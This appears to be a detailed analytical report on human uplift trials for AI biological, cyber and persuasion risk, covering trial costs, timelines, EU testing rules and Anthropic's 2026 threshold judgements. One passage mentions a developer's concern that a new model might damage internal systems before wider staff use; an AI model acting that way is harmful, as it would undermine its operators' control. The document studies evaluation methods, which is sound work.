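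The comparison is fair for the cost of building a test, but it leaves out that a benchmark can be reused. If developers used LAB-Bench on 20 models, for example, creating it would have cost $145,000 per model. A trial can't spread its cost this way, because the team can't easily rerun it on another model. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers may still ask why a study didn't test some other model.

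Righetti answers that models often beat benchmarks within months. A benchmark used mainly to show that models are still worse than experts loses that use once they are better. This is a good reason not to assume that an old benchmark is good value for money. But it may still show whether a new model is better than the last one, which a completed trial can't do.

He also argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. This is true if participants can choose among several models, as they could at Active Site. But such a trial measures how much the whole selection helped, not how much each model contributed. To measure each model's effect, a trial needs a separate arm for each one, with perhaps 76 more people to train, supervise and supply with materials.

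A trial able to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost more. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a 500-person trial would cost about $6.2 million. The actual figure could be lower because the team would not have to pay for the design again, or higher if it needed a second laboratory.

### Is the shortage one of money or of people?

Righetti concludes that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially people good at running operations, and that money matters less. He has an interest in the argument, since he helped to run the trial and his article encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. But there is independent evidence for it. Ten of the 16 researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had worked on only one uplift study. When the team asked interviewees to suggest others, they often named people the team had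 already contacted.

A laboratory trial also needs an unusual mix of skills. It takes people who understand biology, statistics and AI, and people who can keep two sessions a day running for eight weeks. Interviewees in *Studying People to Study AI* suggest one reason AI safety has few such people. Several said their advisers or institutions discouraged research with human participants or didn't see its value, and one said mentors opposed it entirely.

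The same interviews show that a lack of money can still stop a study. One researcher lost a major grant and so could not run a planned experiment on how people interact with AI. A researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Neither study was a biology trial, but a biology trial that needed experienced scientists would face the same problem.

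Large funders could afford a trial like Active Site's. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government's share alone is more than 50 times the cost of the trial. The lab's purposes include speeding up medical research as well as making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the article doesn't mention money for uplift trials.

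Righetti's claim is therefore convincing for another novice trial of similar size, because a funder with $2 million could not hire a second team with the same experience, at least not quickly. The claim is weaker for trials several times larger, and weaker still for trials of experts. It also overlooks that steady funding may be necessary to create the teams Righetti wants, since people are unlikely to build careers around running these trials if each one depends on a new grant.

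### Why trials of experts would be harder

Trials of novices don't show whether AI would help trained scientists create a new weapon, so Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now.

When participants work in teams, each team succeeds or fails as a unit, so a trial needs as many teams as it would otherwise need individuals. Suppose each team has three members and the control teams succeed as often as Active Site's control arm did. Detecting a rise to 30% would take 62 teams, or 186 experts, and detecting a doubling would take 500 teams, or 1,500 experts. There may not be that many suitable people willing to take part.

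An easier task would raise the control group's success rate, but wouldn't necessarily make the trial small. If half of the control teams succeeded, detecting a 15-point improvement would take about 131 teams per arm, or almost 800 experts in all. Researchers might need fewer teams if they gave each one a detailed score rather than a pass or fail, but they would then face the grading problems that affect written-task trials.

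Experts also cost more. Paying 153 experts a hypothetical $100 an hour for 156 hours each would come to about $2.4 million, more than Active Site's whole trial cost. Many wouldn't be able to leave their jobs for half of every working day. Researchers may end up recruiting whoever is available, such as graduate students, whose results might not apply to more experienced scientists.

Security can shrink the pool of participants further. People interviewed for McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard noted that an organisation might have to use its own employees, or only people with a security clearance. AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many of the people who might misuse a model, so a trial that relied on them could misrepresent the risk.

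Scoring is harder too, because original research has no known answer to score against. Researchers could set a problem whose unpublished solution they already know, but such problems are hard to obtain, and an expert might find the answer in related work. They could also ask other experts to judge a team's design, as in Anthropic's written-task trials.

Testing the design in a laboratory would provide better evidence but also create the greatest danger. Active Site could keep its tasks separate for safety, but researchers can't do this as easily when testing whether a team can complete a whole original project. They would need a harmless project that required the same skills as a dangerous one, and reviewers would have to consider what else the team might discover. A strong positive result would also be the hardest to publish, because the details that made it convincing might show others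 how to repeat it.

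## Are trials for persuasion, cyberattack and AI research any faster?

Persuasion trials are much faster than laboratory trials, because researchers can recruit people online and measure the result within minutes. Hacking and programming trials are still slow, even though they don't involve growing cells. Two of the main ones took roughly four or five months to collect their data, compared with the eight weeks Active Site's participants spent in the laboratory. Biology therefore explains only part of the delay. Much of the rest comes from finding suitable people and giving them time to work, and some of those people now refuse to work without AI.

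Economists' trials are slow too. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, covers 741 AI-related studies in the main economics registry. Over half of such studies concern behaviour, education or work. The average study is planned to last 11.3 months, long enough for leading developers to release more than three generations of models.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the audience. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader, and rated their agreement again straight afterwards. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something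 unrelated to politics.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it. Both are in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about ±1.5 points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
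| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, which suggests its advantage came from how much information it could deliver. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

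Recruiting the audience was quick and cheap. For the contest that selected the 87 winners, the team collected 9,475 conversations in three weeks. It paid audience members about £12 an hour, so 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes cost roughly £2,800, not counting surveys, staff or the persuaders' pay. Each audience member's opinion could shift slightly, so every conversation added information. The paper came out about a month after the last conversation. Even in this study, experts took longer to prepare. The debaters had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.

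Measuring opinions immediately also doesn't show whether the change lasts. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after Studies 1 to 3, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A trial of lasting persuasion would therefore take months, however quickly researchers recruited participants.

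These experiments compare AI with people, so they are not uplift trials in the usual sense. But a campaigner can hand a text conversation over to an AI system entirely, and the uplift is then the AI's lead over the campaigner, which would be 8.2 points for an ordinary person and 4.6 for an elite debater.

### Software and AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could bring more capable models sooner. METR has studied part of this effect by measuring how much AI helps software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one.

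Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. At about two hours a task, the trial needed only about 490 hours of work, or 31 hours per developer, which would cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. But data collection ran from February to June 2025, probably because developers were fitting the tasks into their normal work.

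METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The raw results suggested that AI now saved the returning developers 18% of their time (interval from 38% saved to 9% lost) and the new ones 4% (from 15% saved to 9% lost). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

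Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and that AI cuts four of them to two hours each but doesn't speed up the other six. AI would then cut the total from 100 hours to 68. If the developer withholds from the trial the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no time saved. METR thinks this problem affects only a minority of developers and tasks, but they are probably the ones AI helps most, so the true saving is likely to be larger than the measured one.

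METR is considering several changes, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade developers to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but the tasks would be less realistic. That could change the result, since Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials with artificial tasks in which AI reduced the time taken by 21% and 56%. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would prevent developers from choosing tasks according to whether AI might be disallowed, but it would make the trial less able to detect an effect and probably deter even more developers from taking part.

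Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers, including engineers and researchers, typically said that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR finished collecting answers in April and published them in May. Surveys can track what people believe about AI, but they can't replace a control arm, because METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. In addition, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to the survey.

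### When few people work without AI

A control arm without AI can fail in several ways as AI use spreads. CGD compares the difficulty to studying the internet by giving it to a random group while everyone else is rapidly getting it.

People in the control arm may use AI secretly. If 30% of them do and get its full benefit, the measured difference between the arms shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it. Active Site could not prevent this entirely, even with firewalls.

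The people who agree to work without AI may also expect less from it or be worse at using it than others, in which case a trial will tend to understate how much it helps other people. People who normally rely on AI may also have lost some practice at working without it. One of METR's developers compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If they do worse without AI than they would have if they had never used it, the trial will overstate what AI adds, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

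Trials of laboratory novices are less exposed to this problem than METR's. All participants in Active Site's trial had the same tasks, so nobody could withhold the ones that suited AI, and beginners had no habit of doing laboratory work with AI. A trial of experienced scientists working on their own research would be much more like METR's. METR notes that randomised trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because the work done without it will take relatively longer. Giving the control arm an older model would make recruitment easier but bring back the "boiling frog" problem of missing the total increase.

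### Cyberattack

Few published studies compare people attacking computer systems with and without AI. The clearest example is a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI and described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. It had 157 participants, almost the same number as Active Site's trial, and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use AI tools while they worked on a range of security challenges, and the rest could not. The trial was meant to represent attackers less skilled than expert researchers.

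*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that the uplift was not statistically significant. Participants with AI almost never solved the harder challenges, so the trial, like Active Site's, could easily have missed a modest improvement on them.

RAND then compared people with AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions by themselves. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Those agents came only about three months after the human trial ended. Anyone who used the trial's result to judge newer models would have underestimated them.

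Hacking competitions offer quicker evidence because they already have participants and a scoring system. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without them. AI was associated with large productivity gains for experienced teams but worse outcomes for less skilled ones. Given the uneven group sizes, teams appear to have chosen for themselves whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box, the cybersecurity company that published the results, has a commercial interest in the subject.

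*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a study at a 24-hour contest. Participants solved challenges with an AI assistant, while the researchers ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The agent runs provide the AI-only comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but they don't measure uplift by themselves.

Most testers go further and test the AI without human participants. Anthropic, for example, uses cyber competitions to evaluate its models. An AI system can use the same computer a person would, and a program can check whether it has succeeded. Such tests don't show whether a novice could choose a real target, set up the agent properly and avoid being caught. But testers can run them fast enough to keep up with new models, and the RAND comparison suggests that the novice's own technical skill is becoming less important.

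### When the AI does the whole task

If an AI system can do a task alone, the size of the uplift depends mostly on how good the person already was. In the persuasion experiments, AI shifted opinion by about 13 points in every comparison. Its lead was smaller over elite debaters than over ordinary people only because the debaters were more persuasive. A campaign using the AI would get the same 13 points either way. To judge the danger, it would be more useful to know how often the AI succeeds, what it costs and who can access it than how it compares with an unaided novice.

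Biology is further from this point because experiments require physical work, though robots can now do some of it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed experiments, robots in a remotely operated laboratory carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds, the system produced a harmless test protein for 40% less than the lowest previously published cost.

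Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that people in the laboratory mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But staff also did work that needed expertise, correcting the supplied solutions when early results varied too much and improving two of the main ingredients after the third round. Before the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also cautions against giving AI all the credit. The record cost came from reactions in small tubes, a format the team describes testing by hand.

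Robots can also be worse than people at the physical work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an earlier project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, in which a robot followed written instructions for a cloning experiment. The robot achieved 89% of the relative improvement that people got from a method GPT-5 had proposed, but its absolute yields were about ten times lower.

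The Ginkgo project is therefore far from an AI system doing laboratory work by itself. It involved one protein and no living cells, so it provides little evidence about the cell culture and virus production that Active Site's participants had to do. Robots let the team test tens of thousands of mixtures, but the six rounds of experiments still took six months.

Robotic laboratories could still change which human skills matter. Ginkgo's robots did work that a novice would otherwise have to learn, although experts had to set them up, as Olvera would expect. If such laboratories become easier to use, a trial could give novices access to one, with or without AI, and measure whether they can get it to make what they need. The laboratory's staff might notice what someone planning an attack was making, but this trial would leave out that obstacle.

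## How much time is there to test a model before release?

Active Site published its results 237 days after participants started work in the laboratory. In a slightly shorter period of 2026, Anthropic released at least eight models. Developers have much less than 237 days to test each model. Luca Righetti estimated for METR that they have days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and in one case that Anthropic has described in detail, it took about six weeks. European rules give four weeks of testing as an example but set no firm minimum. However, developers choose their own release dates, and Anthropic has shown that it can keep a capable model from the public.

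### The two calendars

The table compares Active Site's trial with Anthropic's releases from 7 April to 9 November 2026. The trial dates are from Hong and colleagues, and the release dates are from Anthropic's system cards, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) and *Announcements*.

| Day | Active Site's trial (day 0 is 26 June 2025) | Anthropic's releases (day 0 is 7 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Laboratory work starts | Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners |
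| 42 | Participants get GPT-5 | |
| 51 | | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 53 | Participants get Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 57 | Laboratory work ends | |
| 84 | | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 151 | Claude Opus 4.5 comes out | |
| 216 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 237 | Results come out | |

During the second period, Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Haiku 5.5 in October.

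The models available to participants changed during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the results mostly reflect older models. Righetti counts four launches during the trial, but two of them may have been from developers whose models Active Site blocked. By the time the results appeared, Opus 4.5 had been available for 86 days.

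Counting every release exaggerates the problem, because many new models are no more capable than ones the developer has already tested. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 5 was weaker than the company's best models. A trial of Mythos Preview would have been a useful guide to both, though people might have found the later models easier to use. Anthropic's policy requires a new published risk analysis only for a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

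Even so, Anthropic released a model more capable than all its previous ones every two to three months, in April, June, September and November. If a trial on Active Site's schedule had started with Mythos Preview on 7 April, its results would have appeared on 30 November, after Anthropic had released three models more capable than Mythos Preview.

Keeping up with the whole industry would be harder. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists seven new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba between 9 and 18 November, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one because they share an underlying model.

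### From a finished model to its release

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. It was concerned that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff started using an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April.

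Anthropic's assessment included the two written-task trials with biologists. Anthropic also gave outside groups, including government organisations, access to the model for testing. Six weeks is longer than Righetti's estimate, but Active Site's participants needed eight weeks for the laboratory work alone. The final version of Mythos Preview was available for less than six weeks, because staff first used an early version.

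Developers can start testing before a model is finished. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during training. It bases its conclusions on the versions it might release and on how capabilities changed during training. A trial could also start with a snapshot, but if the finished model were more helpful than the version participants used, the developer would have to judge whether the difference mattered.

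Even with an early start, a trial as long as Active Site's could not have tested Fable 5.2 before its release. The model came out on 9 November 2026, and its knowledge cutoff, roughly the date of its latest training data, was June 2026. To produce results by the release date, a 237-day trial would have had to start on 17 March, before some of the model's training data existed.

A developer may also need time to act on the results. Righetti estimates, in work published by METR, that teams of engineers probably spent months building recent classifiers for dangerous biological and chemical content. If a trial found large uplift a week before the planned release, a developer without such safeguards would have to delay the release or accept the risk. Righetti therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

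### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including the risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice or, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), comply in another way. The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not start enforcing them until a year later. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 came out before enforcement began, and Fable 5.2 came out afterward.

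The *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose official text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out the Code's testing requirements. It mentions human uplift studies once, in a list of possible methods that also includes benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. A developer that signs the Code must use methods that suit the model and the risk, but doesn't have to use every one listed.

The Code doesn't clearly require a trial. The strongest argument that it sometimes does is that signatories must carry out evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Benchmarks can't measure how much a model helps people, so a state-of-the-art assessment of biological risk arguably needs a trial. But the Code doesn't say which methods meet this standard for which risks, so a developer could argue that advanced benchmarks and expert red teaming are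 enough.

The Code requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests properly. It gives "at least 20 business days", or about four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that allowed only a few days would find that hard to justify. But the 20 days are not a fixed minimum, and the right amount of time depends on the method and how new it is.

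By that standard, a laboratory trial would need much longer, since Active Site's sessions alone took 39 working days. A developer that relied on benchmarks instead might finish in four weeks. Although the Code lists both methods, it therefore gives developers in a hurry a reason to avoid trials.

Signatories must also arrange for qualified outside evaluators to test the model, and give them adequate time and access. A signatory can skip outside testing if it looked for evaluators early and found none who were qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

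To use the second exception, a developer must show that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no other reason to expect the new model to be more dangerous. This is sensible for a smaller or weaker model. But two models with the same benchmark scores could give novices different amounts of help, and a developer that hasn't tested them with people might not notice.

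### What happens after release

Signatories must finish their risk assessment before release, but the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules, may not see all the evidence by then. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit its full report, including detailed test results, up to 15 business days after release. The developer must still provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

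Trials that finish late can still matter under the Code. A developer must update its report if new evidence suggests that its assessment was materially wrong, and a trial that found far more uplift than the developer had assumed would probably count as such evidence. The developer would then have to repeat the assessment and, if it no longer considered the risk acceptable, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. Even without such evidence, a developer must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

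After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This may make it easier for outside researchers to run such a trial. Active Site needed this kind of access. But the Code doesn't require developers to pay for the trial.

All this depends on whether the AI Office can judge if a developer's testing was adequate. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected its requirements to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They still wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. According to the European Commission, the office also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to help them apply the Code consistently. This group could agree on when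 a trial is necessary, which would settle some of the questions the Code leaves open.

For now, developers can release some models without a human trial. Anthropic ran only automated biological and chemical tests on Sonnet 5 because the model did not advance the company's frontier. Sonnet 5's system card lists the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules covered by the company's compliance framework. Anthropic evidently doesn't think either requires an uplift trial for every model.

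### The window is partly a choice

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could use the model's hacking abilities to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require this restriction. The company wanted to learn from the model while developing safeguards for later ones.

Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was then the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had started using 93 days earlier. If the participants and laboratory had been ready, Active Site's laboratory work would have fitted into those 93 days with about five weeks to spare. That might not have been enough time for the analysis and the safety review of the results.

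Anthropic's main concern was hacking, though, and it was not waiting for a biology trial. It believed that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. The case shows that a developer can delay a release for safety reasons, but not that one would wait months for the results of an uplift trial.

A developer can also release a model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only approved users can use Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards adapted for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic did the same with version 5.2. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow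 it to offer Fable to everyone.

This arrangement reduces the need to finish a trial before release, because most people never get the version a trial would test. But it relies on the safeguards working and on Anthropic approving the right organisations. Approved life-science users are also more likely to be trained scientists, the group with the least evidence from laboratory trials.

Restricted access also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a later trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards or remove some users' access, provided that it runs the model on its own computers. According to TecAdmin, this is true of all the November models on its list. Testing before release matters much more for a model that people can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

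### What delay costs

The most obvious cost of waiting is commercial. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta are rapidly releasing models to attract developers and business customers. Anthropic had another reason to move quickly, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It started presenting the offer to investors the day after it released Fable 5.2.

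*Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (Goel) reports that Anthropic cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, making it cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. If Anthropic had waited another 20 business days, it would have released Fable 5.2 on 7 December, after OpenAI's new models and three from Google. A wait of 237 days would have delayed the release until July 2027.

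Delaying a better model also keeps its improvements from users. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 answers up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests. Fewer blocks could help biologists whose ordinary work resembles something dangerous. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more software vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5, so a delay could leave some vulnerabilities unfixed for longer. These figures come from the company selling the models, and some of the gains are modest.

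Delaying a release can also delay safety improvements. Anthropic found that, in programming use, Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused harmless requests more often. While a developer tests the new model, people keep using the old one, including anyone trying to misuse it. This is a good reason not to hold back a model that is safer and only slightly more capable, but a weaker reason to rush the release of one that might give novices far more help with a weapon.

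The benefit of waiting also depends on what other developers do. A delay could keep a dangerous capability out of reach for months if the company is well ahead, but it may do little to protect the public if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger advance than most of its earlier releases, so it was in a better position to wait than it would have been with a model that rivals were about to match.

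If a rule required every developer to test for a minimum period, companies would be less likely to lose customers to competitors by taking time to test. Users would still have to wait, and developers not covered by the rule could still release first. The rule could start with the Code's 20 business days, but that is enough time for a short written-task trial at most.

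## How do developers judge risk when no trial has finished?

Twenty business days is too short for a laboratory trial, so developers rely on quicker evidence when they decide whether to release a model. They compare the model with experts on benchmarks, infer its risk from a model they have already tested, or ask a few experts to try it. If the evidence is inconclusive, they may assume the model is dangerous and add safeguards. Anthropic now does this by default for known biological and chemical weapons. For novel weapons, it still judges each model separately, and in 2026 those judgements depended mostly on small groups of experts.

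### When models overtook the experts

A low benchmark score can help rule out a risk. For example, a model that does badly on virology questions is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make a virus. As late as 2025, Anthropic included "rule-out evaluations" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.1.

For known weapons, this approach stopped working in 2025 as models overtook the experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI's o3 had already beaten almost all of them. In 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 56% for Mythos 5 and 45% for the weaker Sonnet 5. Developers can't rule out danger with a test that every new model passes. Passing can't establish danger either, since Active Site's participants had access to o3 and still completed the core tasks no more often than the control group.

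Other benchmarks have become hard to interpret. One tests whether a model can design DNA that would pass the safety checks of DNA synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten targets and Sonnet 5 for five, but Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, succeeded for only two and one. Anthropic thinks the scoring is at fault, since it may reject some valid designs and accept others that wouldn't work, and plans to drop the test.

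When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it acknowledged that the model had reached the limits of many of the company's most objective tests. Anthropic warned that its conclusions increasingly relied on "subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, one that could cause catastrophic damage.

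In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided this kind of help, so it released the model with its ASL-3 protections, which include security measures against theft of the model and classifiers that block dangerous requests. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for "High" capability.

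Anthropic's response to uncertainty about one model has become its normal practice. In June 2026, the company explained that it would treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It still finds it difficult to say whether its models cross the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on that question, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of the risk.

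A precaution reduces risk only in the uses it covers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This doesn't show that any contractor sought help with a weapon. But the company had relied on these classifiers to judge the risk, and in August it downgraded a verdict it had published in February.

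Anthropic had already become less confident by then. In its cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, it described the remaining risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It dropped the word "very" from Mythos 5 onwards.

### Carrying a judgement over

If a new model is no more capable than an earlier one, Anthropic may reuse its risk judgement from the earlier model. It did this in May 2026 with Opus 4.8, running only automated tests, with no uplift trials or expert red teaming. It found Opus 4.8 weaker overall than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview could not replace the expertise needed for a novel weapon, so it concluded that Opus 4.8 couldn't either.

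A month later, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and reached the same conclusion about it, again without testing it with people. That judgement therefore depended on the one for Opus 4.8, which depended on the one for Mythos Preview. The people who tested Mythos Preview had used an early version, which Anthropic considered comparable to the final one because the two performed similarly on automated tests.

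This saves time, and it is reasonable if the new model is clearly weaker at everything that matters. But if the first judgement was wrong, every judgement based on it may be wrong too. For chemical weapons, the evidence behind the first judgement was limited. Two experts had tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic applied their findings to Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 had done no better than Mythos Preview on the automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry. Neither kind of test shows how much a model would help a person plan a chemical attack.

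A model that is "weaker overall" can also be stronger at some tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the virology test, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview, but it was slightly better at one task that involved predicting the properties of genetic sequences. Anthropic had to decide which tests mattered most. That decision would be safer if Anthropic knew which benchmark scores predict how much a model helps people, which only trials can establish.

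### A threshold that changed

Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons, between the releases of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Under the old definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

Under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, and a field with perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

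The change makes the threshold easier to cross in one way, because a weapon only has to be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19. It makes the threshold harder to cross in another, because a model that greatly speeds up a team's work doesn't count unless it can replace a specialist the team lacks.

The second change mattered within weeks. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the Mythos 5 findings that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This wording is very close to the old definition, although the old definition also required a more destructive weapon.

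Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, and some evidence supports this. When it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that it would probably revise the definition. Read literally, the old definition covered many existing models, since almost any good model makes an expert team more productive, and a threshold that most models cross is of little use. However, Anthropic was both rewriting the threshold and deciding whether its own models crossed it, so outsiders have good reason to examine the evidence closely.

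The new definition also requires a different experiment from an ordinary uplift trial. To find out whether a model can replace a specialist, researchers would need to compare non-specialists who have the model with specialists who don't.

### What the experts found

The table traces Anthropic's judgements on CB-2 during 2026.

| Model | Evidence from people | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
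| Mythos Preview (April) | Two written-task trials, expert red teaming | Not crossed; risk low, "with substantial uncertainty" |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | None | Not crossed, because weaker than Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Three exercises, expert red teaming | Not crossed, but a "much less clear" judgement than before |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | None | Not crossed, because comparable to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | One exercise, expert and non-expert red teaming | Not crossed, because significant weaknesses remain |

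In July, Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It considered the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

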